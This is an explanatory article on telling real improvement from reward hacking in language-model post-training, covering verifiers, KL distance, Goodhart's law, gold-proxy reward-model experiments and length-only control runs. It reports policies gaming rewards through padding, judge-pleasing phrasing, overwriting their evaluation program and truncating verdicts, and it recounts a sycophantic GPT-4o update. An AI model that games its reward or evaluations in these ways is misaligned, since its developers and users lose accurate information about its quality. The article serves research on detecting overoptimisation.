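# Telling genuine improvement from metric gaming in language-model post-training: metrics, held-out sets and experimental designs

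## What overoptimisation is and what an experiment has to rule out

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training, the next stage, turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, distinguishes between reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score comes from a model of people's preferences, and the newer reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where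 the score comes from a check such as comparison with a known answer.

Developers can also use a score without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, they draw n answers to the same prompt and keep the one that scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats this as optimisation too, because the scorer's errors are more likely to determine which answer is kept when there are more candidates.

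The policy is the model being trained. The base model is that model as it stood before the training stage under study, so it may already have gone through supervised fine-tuning. Training maximises a proxy reward, which only approximates the true objective (what the designers want from the model). The proxy reward can rise because the policy improved, because it learned to exploit the measure, or because the measurement was flawed, and the reward alone does not show which.

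### Where the reward comes from

Post-training often optimises a language model against scores from a reward model. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from many such comparisons to give higher scores to the responses people would pick. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that this reduces varied, context-dependent judgements to a single number. Features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can then largely determine the score.

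For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use an ordinary program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. These programs don't check the reasoning, so a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning gets full marks. A checker that compares strings of characters may also reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

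Tasks in medicine, science and open-ended writing rarely have an answer key, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet in the response, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

A verifier is any program or model that checks a response and returns a reward. It makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one study, on a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The survey's main conclusion is that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Random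 mistakes mostly slow learning down, but if a judge credits any answer containing a certain phrase, the policy can learn to include that phrase.

Many developers turn these rewards into updates with DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, say eight, and the verifier scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and shifts the policy towards answers with positive results and away from those with negative ones. If three answers score 1 and five score 0, the average is 0.375, and the normalised scores are about +1.29 for the three and −0.77 for the five. If the verifier accepted one of the three by mistake, the update reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier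 accepts. When all eight answers have the same score, none differs from the average, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

### The typical curve

To check whether a rising proxy reward reflects real improvement, researchers need a reference score, which is the best available measurement of the true objective and is kept out of training. It might come from doctors who read a sample of answers, from a stronger judge, or from tests held out from training. The researchers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and give each one both scores. Typically both scores rise at first, then the reference score flattens, and may fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimisation is training past the point where gains in the proxy reward stop improving the true objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run in which the training score rose to about 0.50 by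 step 1,000, while the share of held-out questions with an exactly matching answer fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward while failing the true objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the term to exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting the visible cases of a test suite, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

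The horizontal axis of the curve shows either training steps or the KL distance, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gauges how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. To estimate it, researchers sample answers y from the trained policy π and compare their probability under π with their probability under the starting model π₀:

KL distance = average over the sampled answers of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

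The distance between the trained model and the starting model is measured in nats. At zero, the two behave identically. At 3 nats, a typical answer sampled from the trained model is about 20 times (e³) as probable under that model as under the starting one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises earlier findings that performance first grows with the square root of this distance, then stalls or falls beyond some point.

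The proxy-reference gap is the proxy reward minus the reference score, provided both use the same scale. A verifier's scores may be too high even before any exploitation, so Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the base model, and always showing the two scores separately.

Optimising a proxy reward does not always make true quality rise and then fall. If the proxy equals the true objective plus a constant, it gives every answer the wrong value but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. A run without a downturn may still contain plenty of reward hacking, because an exploit can be present from the first step or can raise the proxy reward while quality stays level.

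Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does damage. A reference score flattens in the weak case and falls in the strong case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, which is the tail of the discrepancy distribution.

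*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, as when a coach drafts basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds.
- Causal: the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other.
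- Adversarial: the policy manipulates the measure.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They illustrate the causal kind with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. Gao et al. set aside the adversarial kind because they considered their models too weak for it. Models are now capable of it, and Gupta and Joshi review training runs in which policies learned to overwrite the program that evaluated them.

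### Overfitting, contamination and noise

Overoptimisation resembles overfitting but needs a different check. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so its score drops on new questions of the same kind. An overoptimised model keeps its high score on new questions because it has become better at earning the proxy reward. Lambert attributes overoptimisation to the metric itself, which was never quite right. Testing on new questions marked by the same verifier will therefore detect overfitting but not overoptimisation.

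Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because benchmarks are on public websites and developers collect training text from the web. The verifier may work perfectly, but a correct answer no longer demonstrates ability. Developers look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. Failing to detect contamination is weak evidence that there is none. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after 280 steps of reinforcement learning on a deliberately contaminated model, a detection method that had worked well did little better than guessing, while the model's scores went up.

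Noise can change a score even when the data and the verifier have no defects. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model's score varies each time a test is run. Lambert gives figures from the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, who ran their benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The typical standard deviation ranged from 0.16 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, to 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Answer sampling and training have separate seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of a run. Repeating a test with different sampling seeds averages out the variation from sampling, but estimating the variation from training requires training the model again with a different training seed.

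### Seven explanations of one higher score

Suppose a team trains a model to answer medical questions. A judge grades each answer against a rubric, and the average score on a test set goes from 60 to 75 out of 100. There are at least seven possible explanations for the increase.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The answers contain more correct and useful medicine. | Doctors who do not know which model wrote which answer prefer the new ones. Scores also rise on fresh questions and with other judges. |
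| Exploitation of the verifier | The policy found wording that the judge credits wrongly, such as a claim to have covered all the risks without naming any. | The gain shrinks when a stricter judge or a doctor applies the same rubric. Wrongly credited criteria become more common as training goes on. |
| Change of surface form | The answers became longer or tidier, with the same medical content. | The gain disappears between answers of equal length. The base model catches up when the prompt requests long, well-formatted answers. |
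| Recall of leaked answers | The training data contained the test questions. | The gain is large on the old test and small on reworded questions or on questions written after training. |
| Understated baseline | The base model knew the medicine but lost marks because the test cut its answers short or misread their format. | A better prompt or a higher length limit brings the base model close to 75 without any training. |
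| Chance | The team drew lucky answers or had a lucky training run. | Repeats with new seeds scatter widely, and the average gain is much smaller. |
| Selection of the best run | The team trained twenty models and reported the best one. | The chosen model drops back on questions that played no part in the choice. |

Several of these can be true at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real improvement and exploitation growing together as the proxy reward rises. In the medical example, doctors marking on the same scale might give the base model 58 and the trained model 64. Their scores would then have risen by 6 points while the proxy rose by 15, widening the proxy-reference gap from 2 points to 11.

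Length is hard to interpret as a sign of overoptimisation because longer answers are sometimes better. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls length the surface feature that training rewards most and can most easily overdo. But he also cites Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose longer answers did help the people rating them. Word counts alone therefore can't settle whether a model has improved, and someone has to check whether the added words contain anything useful.

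The effects of understating a baseline are large enough to account for many published gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on a standard mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. The number of attempts also matters. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of about 81%, so comparing one model's single attempt with another's best of sixteen is meaningless. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that, without equal evaluation budgets, researchers often overstate how far training has expanded what a model can do.

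Whether chance could plausibly explain a gain depends on the size of the test. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the two averages are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.9 points on 500 questions. A gain of 15 points is then far larger than chance would plausibly produce. On 30 questions the standard error is about 7.7 points, and the same gain is less than two standard errors. Neither figure includes variation between training seeds. Selecting the highest-scoring model adds to the problem. If twenty equally good models have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be nearly 4 points above the group's mean.

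### Second measurements, held-out material and control runs

Researchers have three main tools for choosing between these explanations. One is a second measurement of the same answers, which can separate improvement from exploitation if it does not miss the same errors as the verifier. Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as infallible. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows that several measurements can miss the same problem. The updated model validated nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, offline benchmarks had looked good and users in trials had preferred the new version. Expert testers noticed that something felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery, and it withdrew the update after three days.

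A held-out set consists of prompts, tests or benchmarks that neither training nor model selection has used. It guards against overfitting and against picking the luckiest of many runs, and recently written questions also guard against leaked answers. If a team uses a test set to choose among twenty models, the set is no longer held out, even if no model trained on it. A held-out set also does not protect against exploitation of the training verifier if the same verifier scores the held-out answers.

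A control run is a training run identical to the one under study except for one changed part, such as the reward. The medical team could train the same base model again with a reward for length alone. If that model also reached 72, the medical content of the original reward could account for at most 3 of the 15 points. A random reward is an even stricter control. Gupta and Joshi recommend it as a routine baseline, along with repeated seeds and more than one model family, because some models have improved on mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random rewards. A comparison with the untrained base model cannot show whether a gain depends on what the reward measures, because it includes every effect of training.

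## A large reward model standing in for human judges

Finding where a reference score peaks requires scoring many checkpoints on many prompts. Using human raters for this is expensive because they often disagree, and neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that a reliable comparison takes many ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, avoids this expense by using a gold reward model in place of human raters. Most of the experiments in this section build on the paper's design.

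### The gold model and its proxies

The gold model has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The experiment treats its scores as the truth and has four steps:

1. A policy wrote two answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scored both, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 such comparisons and set a tenth aside for validation.
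3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the recorded preferences.
4. They optimised against one proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold score can serve as a reference because optimisation never uses it directly, and producing it takes only computing time. To study the effect of proxy size, the researchers held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons.

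One of the paper's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge". With 100 candidates, it selected a rambling answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, so the paper's curves average over many questions.

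### One scale for two scores

A reward model learns from comparisons, so only the differences between its scores have a meaning. If r is the score, the usual formula for the probability that answer a beats answer b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a raw proxy score of 7 and a raw gold score of 2 do not show a gap of 5.

Gao and colleagues recentred each reward model's scores by subtracting its average score for the initial policy's answers. Both curves therefore start at 0 and show the gain over the initial policy. The researchers also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation.

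The proxies needed a further correction because their training labels recorded only the winner. If the gold model gives one answer a 55% chance of beating another, the label still treats this as a certain win, and the proxy learns score differences of the wrong size. The researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its probabilities best matched the gold model's on validation data. Without this step, a proxy that ranked every answer correctly but spread its scores twice as widely as the gold model would make every gain look twice as large.

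### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score R closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial climb, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers fitted both separately for each method. The logarithm is natural and applies to d, not to the KL distance. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting point. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

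Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1).

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The number of candidates follows from

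KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking the initial policy's possible answers by proxy score, with ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density over the selected answers is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two answers tie. A distance of 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 candidates.

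| Candidates (n) | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Ten candidates give 72% of the largest possible gain, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 candidates loses only 0.09. A team that stopped at 100 candidates would see no downturn.

The peak in reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning peak is at about 20 nats. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.36, moves that peak to 35 nats, while the same change moves the best-of-n peak by only 23%. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore cause a large error in estimating when to stop a reinforcement-learning run.

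Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted the formula to match the new scores. For reinforcement learning, they had seen the whole curves before they settled on a formula, so extrapolating from short distances to long ones was a weaker test. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

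Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies did little better than guessing. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve it, but training it on 8,000 different comparisons did. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL distance.

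### KL distance as a gauge of optimisation

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In the OpenAI experiments, this KL penalty worked like early stopping. A larger penalty made training settle closer to the starting point but did not change the gold score at a given distance. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

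The distance is not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar gain. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the distance, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Equal distances from the starting model can mean very different things, because the distance depends on how common a feature already was and not on whether it is harmful. If a feature appears in a fraction p of the starting model's answers, making it universal while changing nothing else moves the model −log p nats. Making a harmless greeting universal when it appears in one answer in 150 therefore moves the model 5 nats, while doing the same with a harmful habit that appears in one answer in ten moves it only 2.3.

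*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small run in which accuracy fell while the logged KL distance was still tiny. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, and ignored correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the KL distance rose from 0.00093 to 0.00725, while the number of correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28.

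This was a single run on a small test, and the drop of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.5. The paper also does not give the unit of the logged KL distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of 0.00725 nats per answer could change accuracy by at most about 6 points from the starting model's, so the logged figure is more likely to be an average per token (a word or part of a word). At 150 to 200 tokens per answer, it would come to between 1.1 and 1.5 nats per answer, so a KL value below 0.01 is not reassuring until its unit is known.

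By the end of the run, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the policy stopped giving verdicts. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, but the policy had learned to write until it hit the 256-token limit, which cut that line off. The share of responses with a properly formatted verdict fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had one, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% of such responses before training. The policy certainly gamed the reward, but only a test with a higher token limit could show whether its legal reasoning got worse. The starting model already left out the verdict in a tenth of its responses, so training could easily reinforce the habit.

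### What noise alone predicts

The simplest explanation for a proxy-reference gap is random error. Suppose that the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Selecting high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. This is regressional Goodhart. With both scores recentred to average 0, the expected true score of an answer with proxy score s is

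s × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true scores and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 corresponds to a true gain of 1. The gap widens as optimisation continues, but the true score keeps rising.

The gold scores at OpenAI rose and then fell, which this kind of noise cannot fully explain. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. This is their interpretation, and they did not isolate the mechanism in an experiment.

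If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest-scoring answer may simply be the one with the largest error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the base model, even with a KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, which makes heavy-tailed errors a less likely cause of the downturns seen so far.

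However, independent noise, whatever its distribution, can cancel the gain but cannot push average quality below its starting level, as long as optimisation always favours higher proxy scores. If a reference score ends up clearly lower than the base model's, the proxy's errors must depend on what the answers are like.

### Why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed test set, which is the share of answer pairs where the preferred answer scores higher. This measure counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but optimisation concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses proxy rewards that have the same distribution of scores but rank the answers differently. Optimising against any of them moves the policy by the same KL distance, but the quality of the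 resulting policy's answers depends mainly on whether the proxy ranks the best answers correctly.

Three hypothetical proxies illustrate the problem. Each is 75% accurate on random pairs. The table gives the average true rank of the answer each one selects, on a scale from 0 (the worst answer the policy could write) to 1 (the best). A random answer averages 0.50.

| Where the proxy errs | Best of 4 | Best of 100 |
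|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, through normal noise with the same variance as the true scores | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| In the worse half of answers, which it puts in reverse order | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| In the better half of answers, which it puts in reverse order | 0.66 | 0.51 |

With the better half reversed, selecting among 100 candidates gives almost no improvement, even though selecting among four had helped. Measuring accuracy would not distinguish this proxy from the other two.

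In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with different shares of the training labels flipped. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

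Accuracy and this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy was informative, but proxies of similar accuracy led to very different policies. Wen and colleagues also derived the relationship that normal noise alone would produce and found outliers that it could not explain. Under heavy optimisation, scores hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

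These ten models differed mainly in their label noise. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models with more varied origins on mathematics problems. They fitted the best-of-n formula to the proxy curve and to the reference curve, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the reference curve. A value of 0 means the curves coincide. They also checked how well 16 kinds of test set predicted this measure.

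The worst test set paired a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from an early version of GPT-4, and accuracy on it explained 3% of the variation between reward models. The best test set, which explained 94%, used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models and required every correct solution to outscore every incorrect one. Length was one cause of the difference, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and step-by-step machine solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could separate them without evaluating the mathematics.

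Kim and colleagues warn against designing test sets to match their measure as closely as possible. One test set that tracked it especially well explained 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, while a different design explained 83%. The comparison used only 14 reward models, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Ensembles and training without a reward model

The gold-proxy design also lets researchers test remedies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They trained five proxies on the same data with different seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average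 minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, using the lowest proxy score or penalising disagreement between proxies prevented any visible fall in the gold score. Averaging the proxy scores did not prevent a fall when the labels were noisy, because one proxy that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. Training against a single proxy required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced the final gold score.

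The five proxies shared their pretrained model and their data and differed only in random initialisation and the order of the examples. An ensemble can remove errors that vary between its members, but not an error common to all of them. The improvement therefore suggests that the errors came from these random differences in training. Coste and colleagues plotted KL distance for reinforcement learning with a different estimator, which averages half the square of the log-probability ratio. An answer with a log ratio of 3 counts as 4.5 in that estimator and as 3 in the ordinary one, so distances from the two papers are not directly comparable.

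Some post-training methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting model. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold model to compare the policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

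The policy's win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. When the limits on distance were loose, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before any example had been repeated, so the decline cannot come from repeated training on the same pairs. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the logarithmic term in the reinforcement-learning formula.

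DPO also yields an implicit reward, calculated from how much more likely an answer has become during training. Within each model size, the accuracy of this reward had no discernible relationship with policy quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the downturn, which shows that the policies were exploiting more than answer length.

### The gold model is also a learned model

The main objection to the design is that the gold model has flaws and may share them with the proxies. In the OpenAI experiments, both came from the GPT-3 family, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. For the riddle about holes, for example, the proxy selected an answer about a pothole from 30,000 candidates. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55 and the usual solution, "A sponge", at 0.48, so the pothole counted as an improvement under the experiment's definition.

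If both models overrate the same kind of answer, both curves rise and the gap between them stays small. True quality would then peak before the gold curve does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design omits any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The gold model may also be unreliable on the unusual text that a heavily optimised policy writes, so part of a measured decline could be spurious. The gold curve can therefore overstate or understate true quality.

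The design is more reliable when researchers use it to compare methods. Coste and colleagues scored single proxies and ensembles with the same gold model, so that model's errors would reverse the ranking only if they favoured one method over the other. Researchers can also replace the gold model with something less closely related to the proxies, such as a panel of judges from different developers or a task whose correct score a program can compute. Changing the judge does not help by itself. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 as their gold standard but deliberately had it write the grading rubrics as well as judge the results.

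Kim and colleagues provide the most direct check. They calculated their measure of overoptimisation on mathematics problems twice, once with a gold reward model and once with the correctness of each final answer. Both versions ranked the 16 test sets in almost the same order. However, they had chosen that gold model because it performed best on such problems, and the check cannot be repeated on open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

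The alternative there is to go back to human judges. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call full training runs the best test of a reward model but consider them too expensive for routine use. In one such test, described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, researchers used nine reward models to choose preferred answers, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models. Votes on the finished models can rank the nine reward models, but finding the point at which a policy began to decline would also require votes on its earlier checkpoints.

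## Training on response length alone

The gold-model design keeps the training reward and adds a second score, whereas a control run can replace the reward itself. Earlier work had noticed that training on human preferences makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement a reward for length alone could reproduce.

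They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference data.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the preferences | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to open-ended questions | Human raters | 19,600 |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Upvotes from the site's users | 100,000 |
| RLCD | Conversations over several turns | Automatic, with prompts that request better or worse answers | 40,000 |

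For each dataset, they trained a reward model and optimised a policy against it using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of similar length

To see how much of the reward gain came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers of the base model and the trained policy by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the base model's average reward from the policy's. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models. Dividing the result by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that remains when answers of similar length are compared.

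Here is an invented example with two buckets and 100 answers from each model.

| | Base model | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80 answers, average reward 0.0 | 20 answers, average reward 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Long answers | 20 answers, average reward 1.0 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All answers | Average reward 0.20 | Average reward 0.92 | 0.72 |

Each bucket holds 100 answers in total, so the two gains count equally. Their average is 0.15, which is 21% of the total gain of 0.72. The remaining 0.57 comes from writing more long answers. The proportion of long answers rose by 60 percentage points, and they scored 0.95 more than short ones (averaged over the two models), so the contribution is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

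In the actual experiment, the share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the figure was higher on Stack because the base model's answers were already close to the length limit and because technical questions may depend more on content.

The WebGPT figure is fragile because training lengthened the answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both models, and only those buckets allow a comparison. Stack had the same problem. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, but the total gain on WebGPT fell from 0.82 to 0.20.

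These shares describe the proxy reward, not the quality of the answers. If a policy learns to add an explanation the reader needs, the answer moves to a longer bucket and the extra reward counts as a length effect. A gain within a bucket, however, may come from a confident tone or neat formatting.

### A reward that ignores content

For the control run, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

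reward = 1 − |len/L − 1|

Here len is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, while answers of 100 and 212 tokens both earn 0.64, regardless of their content. Another baseline involves no training and keeps the longest of eight answers sampled from the base model.

AlpacaFarm simulates human preferences by querying twelve judges built on OpenAI models. It compared each method's answers with the base model's on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

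| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences between the first two rows are within the noise. The improvement over the base model is not evidence that the policy learned what the reward was supposed to teach. The same is true of the gains in some mathematics scores from training on random rewards.

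However, the policies learned more than just to write longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight baseline but won 56% of comparisons, compared with 48% for the baseline. A judge that only favoured longer answers would have produced the opposite order. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this, because it discourages repetition and other unnatural padding and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer, but the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. A length reward with a KL penalty may therefore be a crude way to reward more informative answers.

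The simulated judges could still favour longer responses, which would inflate both win rates. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and give the win rates less weight than the reward analysis. The table also compares each policy only with the base model, so two policies with equal win rates may be good at different things. Human raters or fact-checkers would have to compare the two policies directly to show whether training on the learned reward produced any improvement that the simulated judges missed.

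The best evidence that a reward model can learn more than length comes from the Stack dataset. The researchers removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the base model's 203, and beat the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on data balanced the same way was 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing.

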